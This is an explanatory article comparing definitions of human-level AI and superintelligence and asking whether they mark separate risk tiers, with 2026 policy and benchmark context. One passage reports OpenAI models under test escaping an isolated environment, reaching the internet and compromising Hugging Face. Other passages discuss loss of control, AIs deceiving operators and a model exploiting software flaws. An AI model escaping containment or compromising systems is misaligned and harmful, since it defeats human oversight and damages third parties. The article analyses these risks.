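# Human-level AI and superintelligence: the capability gap and whether it marks two levels of risk

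## The two terms and the dispute over risk

Human-level AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds people across virtually all intellectual tasks, not just in one field such as chess. Researchers and companies define both terms somewhat differently, but the larger dispute is over whether they mark two levels of risk. Some people would accept human-level AI under safeguards but prohibit superintelligence. Others think the risk rises continuously as AI becomes more capable, with no natural threshold at either level.

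In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that reflects the first position. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence permanently. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders justified the bill by saying that a system smarter than human beings "could act independently of human control". The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also calls for a halt specifically to superintelligence.

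People who doubt the line can answer that a system may be dangerous long before it is superintelligent. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, points out that an AI with exceptional hacking skills might be practically impossible to shut down even if it were not an AGI. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a milder case that has already happened, in which OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sanders' office cites such incidents in support of the ban, but they support controls on existing systems at least as well.

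Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also place human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuum of machine intelligence. They suggest that society may go through a series of transformative changes, rather than the single jump usually expected when human-level AI arrives. This claim about capability and its effects on society does not settle how danger grows, which depends largely on how control fails. If people's ability to correct AI declines a little with every gain in capability, safeguards should tighten with each gain, and a ban at one point looks arbitrary. If that ability holds up well until AI can outthink the people checking it, and then collapses, a ban just below that point makes sense.

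### Where the terms came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the current vocabulary. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

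Good added to that last sentence the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay on the singularity includes the condition, but Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who took up Good's argument in a study of how fast such a process might grow, ends the quotation before it. Leaving it out turns the passage into a prediction of plenty, when Good made the whole benefit depend on an unsolved problem. Good still favored building such a machine, and wrote in his opening sentence that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of one.

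The third step is the weak one, because a chain of machines that each design a better one becomes an explosion only if each improvement makes the next easy enough to find. Good doesn't address this condition when he says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and Yudkowsky notes that many people have questioned the claim since. The argument also starts from a machine that is already far more intelligent than any human. It gives no reason to treat human level as a threshold, and an AI that merely equalled good engineers could presumably help to design its successor too.

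The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most widely quoted definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This excludes a chess engine, which excels in only one domain, and any system that is only slightly better than people. Others have since set a higher standard by changing the comparison. Genewein and colleagues, for example, measure superintelligence against large organisations of humans.

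Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, traces the term AGI to a different group, researchers who kept at it through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a low point in the field's cycle of boom and bust. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". "General" referred to breadth. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and these researchers fully expected AGI to go on to become superintelligence because they saw no reason to think humans were the pinnacle.

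The term then spread to companies and investors, and its meaning shifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence or consciousness. He treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. On that basis, he and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, rejects the claim even for the systems of 2026, arguing that a truly intelligent machine should not need the entire internet to learn.

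### Concepts the dispute relies on

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing a board game or driving a car. General AI can do about as wide a range of tasks as people can. The leading systems of 2026 are general, but their strengths and weaknesses are very different from a person's. According to AISafety.info, AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at all of them. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", and it makes "human-level" an awkward label for any real system.

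Developers train a model by feeding very large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing the numbers bit by bit until the output improves. Running the finished model is a separate activity, and a developer with enough chips can run many copies at once. Both use computing power, or compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute as it did the year before, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

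Ten years of that growth would be a factor of ten billion. Someone who can run one copy of a model today could then run more copies than there are people. The authors call this hypothetical, attach considerable uncertainty to each factor, and single out the growth in investment as open to scepticism. Still, the arithmetic explains why some people think more machines, without any new idea, might be enough to get from human-level AI to something much stronger.

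Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Oversight means that people, or systems they trust, check the AI's work and correct or stop it. Each can make up for failures in the other, because good oversight catches a badly aligned system before it does much harm, and overseers have less to catch when a system is well aligned. Superintelligence threatens this arrangement because people may be unable to judge work they do not understand.

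The harms people fear fall under misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person directs an AI to do damage and the AI obeys, so making it more obedient to its user does not help. In loss of control, AI systems act against human interests and people cannot correct or stop them. Some worries involve both. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that even if companies learn to control superintelligence, it will then obey "a tiny handful of people". Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, told CBS News that the probability of losing control within a few decades is "way above 50%", assuming a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. His figure is a personal judgement about one bad scenario, not a measured risk.

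Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, and takeoff speed refers to how long this lasts. Estimates range from months to decades. A short takeoff would leave governments little time to regulate human-level AI as a separate stage before superintelligence arrived. A risk tier is a level of danger with its own safeguards or prohibitions. The Sanders and Casar bill has two tiers, requiring approval for advanced AI and prohibiting anyone from building superintelligence.

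### AI at the end of 2026

By December 2026 the best AI systems were far better than almost everyone at parts of mathematics but still unreliable at much ordinary work. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, produced with the company's model Claude. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported on 23 November that the proof was still undergoing mathematical scrutiny. Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described it as machine-verified, and added that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Mowshowitz (2026),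 in *AI #196*. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, considers its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent but in many ways less useful. There is no agreement on whether any of this amounts to AGI, because no generally accepted empirical test for it exists, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which collects those September scores.

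### How business and politics use the words

Some company leaders have nevertheless announced that AGI is here. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society observes that neither man specified a definition or a test. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News the same month that AI systems were "nowhere near" matching the general capabilities of humans. Claims of AGI without a definition do little to refute the cynical view of Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, that the companies' definitions are political instruments, which draw attention to the abilities a company happens to sell and help to justify its business model.

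The Riemann proof shifted the dispute to the term "superintelligence". On 22 November, Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (Mint, *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since no car could yet drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports other users' objection that driverless cars already carry paying customers. Musk is pointing to a strength in AI's jagged profile of abilities, and LeCun to a weakness. A mathematical proof shows great ability in one field, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires it in virtually all fields.

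Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word "superintelligence" in both a forecast and a warning. He thinks raw intelligence is no longer what keeps AI from matching the best humans, and that the remaining gaps are in know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports that he also finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are in every domain, and that he opposes any "handover" of society to AI. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* describes a "narrative battle" among the companies and reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the same day for an industry-wide cap on AI development.

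In Washington, the word "superintelligence" is now used very loosely. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," and the next day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban it, but the two sides meant quite different things by the word. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A program that recommends films would seem to qualify. MeriTalk's *Trump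 Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Under that definition, the bill would have banned human-level AI as well. By 23 September the definition covered AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The new wording lacks Bostrom's "greatly", so the ban would still cover a system only slightly better than people at most things, which by the usual definitions is much closer to human-level AI than to superintelligence.

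## What counts as human-level AI

Calling an AI "human-level" compares it with people but doesn't specify the comparison. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who popularized the term AGI among computer scientists, described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg, point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that this description leaves open which people and which tasks. A tester must also decide under what conditions the system works and how reliably it has to succeed. Any of these choices can change whether the same system counts as human-level.

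Most adults cannot program, so a model that writes short working programs beats the median adult but may still be worse than the median programmer. Morris and colleagues compare an AI only with adults who have the relevant skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That sample suits the paper's aim of measuring general faculties such as attention and reasoning, but it would set a low bar for skilled work.

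Definitions also differ in which tasks they include. Most leave out physical work, although one of the tests proposed by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, is to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Some definitions cover "most" tasks and others cover every task, so a system with a few persistent weaknesses could meet the former but not the latter.

The test conditions include time, tools and cost. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. They would also give human volunteers the same tools as the AI. If the AI can search the internet during a history test, the result no longer measures what it remembers.

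Reliability matters most in long jobs. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and the worker never catches them. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that an AI can do a job, and Burnell and colleagues warn that a system may give very different results when it repeats the same task.

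### Grading against skilled adults

Morris and colleagues grade AI on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do that well). To count as general in their scheme, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are their ratings from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
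|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None yet |
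| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A "Competent AGI" must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better at some. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

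The table can also be used to compare other people's definitions. The view of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that AGI had already arrived in 2023 corresponds to Emerging. Morris and colleagues consider Competent the best match for many existing definitions, including Legg's, and they put OpenAI's definition at Virtuoso. People who agree on what a system can do may therefore disagree on whether to call it AGI, because their thresholds can be three levels apart.

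The weak point is the word "most", because Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark and decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be "a very high percentage", which would be much harder to reach than a bare majority, though probably not 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares how well definitions of AGI can settle such claims, gives the framework only partial credit for testability, because the framework describes what a future test should look like but does not supply one.

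### Scoring ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". To measure this, they divide cognition into ten domains, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that underlies many human intelligence tests, and adapt the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

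| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

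The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, so there is no official score for the systems that companies have since called AGI.

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but unevenly. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the high scores to the vast training data available in those areas. They compare the missing memory to amnesia, because the AI has to relearn the context in every interaction.

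Developers work around this weakness by giving a model a very long "context window", the text it can consider at once. The model can then work with a whole codebase without having learned it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. The method is expensive, and they say it fails for jobs that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience. Their diagnosis of the memory problem seems right, but a customer who gets the finished work may not care how the AI remembered what it needed.

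The equal weights behind the total are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit, and an AI could score 90% with no long-term memory. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. A score of 100% requires mastery of everything tested, which is a higher standard than a college degree and more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests.

Burnell and colleagues prefer profiles too. They would plot a system's percentile among people on each of ten faculties, including social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). A system above the human median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each, while one below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. So far they have drawn profiles only for hypothetical systems, because several faculties, including learning and attention, lack good tests.

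### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is closer to what employers and governments care about than a memory test is. It is also demanding, since the AI must work with little direction and outperform the people it replaces. Morris and colleagues object that some parts of intelligence have no clear economic value. They add that law or custom might keep an AI out of a job it could do, so they would count the ability whether or not anyone uses it.

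METR's *AGI*, a guide from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines the term as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. This work includes complex projects that last months, so the definition implicitly requires reliability and memory. The guide also mentions definitions based purely on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a measure because the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.

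The AI Impacts surveys ask AI researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and separately when they expect the "full automation of labor". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median answers in the 2023 survey were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. It attributes the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. It adds that rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A 69-year gap in a single survey is a good reason to distrust any forecast of "AGI" that doesn't define the term.

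### Whether there is a human level at all

In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre raises two objections to the idea of human-level AI. The first is that people differ enormously in how well they do each kind of cognitive work, so there is no single human level to reach. The second is that intelligence has many dimensions, and an AI's strengths need not go together the way a person's do. Even if everyone agreed on a human level for each ability, an AI would be far above it on some and well below it on others.

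Percentiles deal with the variation among people fairly well. Heights vary too, and "taller than 90% of adults" is easy to understand. The unevenness of AI abilities is the more serious objection, because any overall grade has to trade strengths against weaknesses. If an employer needs a system that can both do mathematics and remember yesterday's instructions, brilliant mathematics doesn't make up for forgetting the instructions.

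Uneven abilities also affect the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AGI means matching people on every ability, a system qualifies only when its weakest ability reaches human level, and by then its other abilities may far exceed anyone's. Aguirre's definition of "full" AGI is stricter, requiring a system to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence. Such a system would already be superhuman in any ordinary sense. A policy that allowed "AGI" but banned "superintelligence" would therefore permit very different machines depending on which definition of AGI it used.

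Aguirre still keeps a rough scale, because he thinks its levels correspond to important changes in AI's effects on society. He says people experience AI of about average human ability as a smart but limited temp worker who makes them more productive. AI that could compete with experts would work independently and reliably, with only occasional dumb mistakes. This difference could start to matter quite suddenly, even if AI improves smoothly. Someone who still has to do or check a tenth of the work keeps their job, but may lose it once AI can handle that tenth too.

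This defends a rough human level well for questions about employment, but less well for questions about danger. Morris and colleagues expect mostly misuse and accidents at levels below Expert, large-scale job losses at Expert, and the most extreme risks, such as an AI that deceives its operators, at Virtuoso and above. But a dangerous act may need only a few abilities. They recognize this when they warn that strong knowledge of chemical engineering could arrive before strong ethical reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to AI that could engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure, and say that such systems could come before or after AGI.

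### GPT-6 Astra under three definitions

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because its published results are very strong but very uneven. Besides its near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests building tools that break into software. On OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer, it scored about seven points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and much lower on AutomationBench, which tests automating multi-step workflows. These figures come from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

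Astra's most disputed result is on ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of these environments. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test, which deletes its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when the surrounding software let it keep that reasoning. Business Standard reports that both scores came from the same model.

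Which score counts depends on the comparison. The standard test is better for comparing companies, especially since rival developers cannot use the software behind the higher score, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember what they have just tried. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

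There is a reasonable case that Astra is a Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' levels. It learned unfamiliar games well enough to use fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of their levels, and Morris and colleagues consider learning new skills an essential ability. But the office scores are not percentiles, so finding out whether 59.3% beats half of skilled office workers would require giving those workers the same tasks, tools and time. The case also depends on reading "most cognitive tasks" generously, because Astra probably doesn't qualify if the phrase means nearly all of them.

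Astra looks less like human-level AI under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Astra works with less supervision than any earlier OpenAI model, but it scores 41.4% on multi-step workflows, which makes it hard to describe in those terms. Its mathematical ability matters much less here than it would in a general comparison of intellect, because proving theorems is only a small part of the economy.

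Astra has not been shown to meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and its most famous strengths barely count toward it. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, which they test only up to calculus, so even solving a centuries-old problem would add nothing to the score. They place ARC-AGI-style puzzles under reasoning, where GPT-5 was only three points short of full marks. GPT-5's largest gap was in storing memories, where it scored none of the 10 points. These require a system to recall yesterday's conversation, for example, or keep following a correction it received last week. Keeping its reasoning through one game is much closer to working memory. If Astra also scored zero on storage, it could not get above 90% overall.

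The definitions conflict because they treat strengths and weaknesses differently. Morris and colleagues allow weaknesses as long as performance on most tasks is good enough. Under the charter's standard, failures at ordinary work count heavily against a system. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for ability beyond the human standard.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the best-known claim when he launched Astra in September. He said people may look back and conclude that AGI was created "about this time", possibly with this model. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes a looser version, that the AGI era is beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". This threshold is not very informative, since any of three successive models might have crossed it.

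OpenAI has not officially called Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*). Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly dismissed the term as "very poorly defined" and little more than marketing (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Altman has a point about the vagueness, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI, and the published results do not show that Astra meets that definition.

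Marcus, who complained that Jensen Huang declared AGI without giving evidence, has his own ten-point definition and says Astra meets only one or two of the points, according to Business Today. His list is stricter than most, and Astra's failure to meet it does not refute the more modest claim that Astra is as good as a typical skilled adult at most intellectual tasks, which is plausible. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, calls Astra a "meaningful step change" but says its result on the test is not proof of AGI, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

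Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't change this much, because it isn't evidence of good memory or reliability at ordinary work. The stronger claim, that AI can now replace people at most of their paid work, remains unsupported.

Neither claim is much help in judging how dangerous Astra is. OpenAI restricted some of Astra's abilities to a small group of vetted users because the model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and exploit them largely by itself. In testing, it found and exploited two such flaws in the engine that runs code in Google Chrome. Astra still fails at many routine office workflows, and fixing that weakness might settle the argument over AGI without making the model better at hacking.

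## What counts as superintelligence

A definition of superintelligence, like one of human-level AI, has to specify which people, tasks and test conditions to use. It also has to specify how far the system must exceed people. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" leaves open both the margin and the kind of advantage that counts. He describes three forms of superintelligence, one that thinks faster than people, one that combines many minds, and one that thinks better.

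### Speed, numbers and quality

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think like the original. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of an emulation that runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a brain, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

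A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human mind would spend most of its time waiting whenever it needed something from the physical world. Bostrom imagines such a mind watching a friend's dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for several hours. He exaggerates a little, since a one-meter fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general fields, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Adding members or organizing them better can make it more capable. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's view that collectives excel at problems that break into parts that members can work on in parallel and check separately. When designing a smartphone, for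 example, one team can work on the battery while another works on the screen.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between people and other animals. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein invented but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have. This claim can't be tested, but it illustrates the kind of problem the category is meant for, one on which extra people don't help.

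Quality is harder to distinguish from speed. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including a very intelligent one. Bostrom's claim is therefore about what people can do in practice, and a large enough difference in speed might look like a difference in quality.

Speed and numbers are easier to tell apart. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups also lose time communicating. The guide concludes that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable group can, although a group may benefit from its members' different knowledge and approaches.

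Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others. For instance, a very fast mind could spend what felt like centuries designing a better one. If he is right, the forms differ mainly in what they can do at first.

### How far above people

The least demanding definitions compare an AI with individual people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines superintelligence as surpassing human beings, by any margin, in virtually all domains. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, require a system to far exceed the best human brains. A system slightly better than the top specialist in every field would meet only the first definition.

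In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre counts AI as superintelligent only if it outperforms collective human expertise. As a bare minimum, he suggests imagining many AIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed, and coordinate extremely well.

If smaller advantages over humans are already dangerous, a high bar for superintelligence excludes some dangerous systems. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a small intellectual advantage can bring a large practical one. It cites the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. Smallpox and local allies also helped the conquistadors, which weakens the example, but it is still a fair warning against assuming that an AI below the bar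 for superintelligence must be manageable.

Other definitions require more than ability. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane revive Good's word "ultraintelligence" for AI that surpasses all human intelligence and can also improve its own architecture. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes levels of AI that depend partly on how much a system's abilities grow per unit of resources it spends on its own initiative. Chojecki offers a proof that, under certain conditions, an agent that improves itself fast enough will eventually become better than humans at any task.

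Good argued that self-improvement would follow from ultraintelligence. Including self-improvement in the definition makes his conclusion true by stipulation. It would also exclude a machine that could outthink everyone on Earth but couldn't redesign itself.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) argues for dropping the progression from AGI to superintelligence, because humans aren't truly general either and generality is therefore the wrong goal. It proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that they do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. The definition depends on what a system can learn rather than what it can already do. But "anything important" is very broad, so a system that met this definition would look rather like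 the general intelligence the paper rejects.

### Better than a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete of the demanding definitions. They take AGI to be a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence to be one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

To make this more definite, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them and finish faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which means in a year at most. If there were 30,000 experts, they would do 300,000 person-years of work.

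The 2010 cutoff is there because people become more capable as their tools improve, which complicates any comparison with them. Without it, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no AI could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology wouldn't be enough to build one.

They also compare the AI with the best that such a group could achieve, whether through teamwork or its most brilliant member. The standard therefore doesn't drop if working as a group would hold that member back.

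Nobody can run this test, because no one has ever organized 30,000 experts around one problem under those conditions, let alone around nearly every problem. The test is mainly useful for ruling systems out. For example, an AI that does in an hour what would be a good day's work for an expert falls far short of it.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system counts as superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. This bar is higher, possibly much higher, because people might still improve a very capable AI's results long after the AI had overtaken people working without one.

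They set it aside because it encourages the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still have to use the AI to produce things that people find worthwhile. This is an objection to the name and what it suggests, and the test itself has some merit. Researchers could give the same tasks to an AI with and without human partners, without having to imagine the experts of 2010. The test also bears more directly on oversight, because if people could catch the AI's mistakes and send the work back, the pair would do better than the AI alone. When the pair does no better, human checking has stopped helping on those tasks.

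### A mathematical measure of intelligence

Genewein and colleagues see no need for sharp boundaries between AGI and superintelligence, because they think of intelligence as a continuum. Their model for this is a measure that two of them, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, published in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter reviewed many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns this into a number:

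**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions |
| μ | An environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards |
| E | All environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
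| K(μ) | The environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Σ | Add up the weighted results |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An environment can be as simple as a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. An intelligent agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards over this game and infinitely many others.

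The environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. An agent that prefers 10 scores higher under this weighting. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts only 1/1,024 as much.

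This formula doesn't refer to people, so "human level" is wherever people score on the scale, with no natural step there. An agent that acts at random scores very low, and one that keeps simple statistics on which actions bring rewards scores higher. Agents that remember more and plan further ahead generally score higher than that. Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would fall. They suspect that people may do less well in complex environments than we might expect, since much of the human brain is specialized for information from the human senses.

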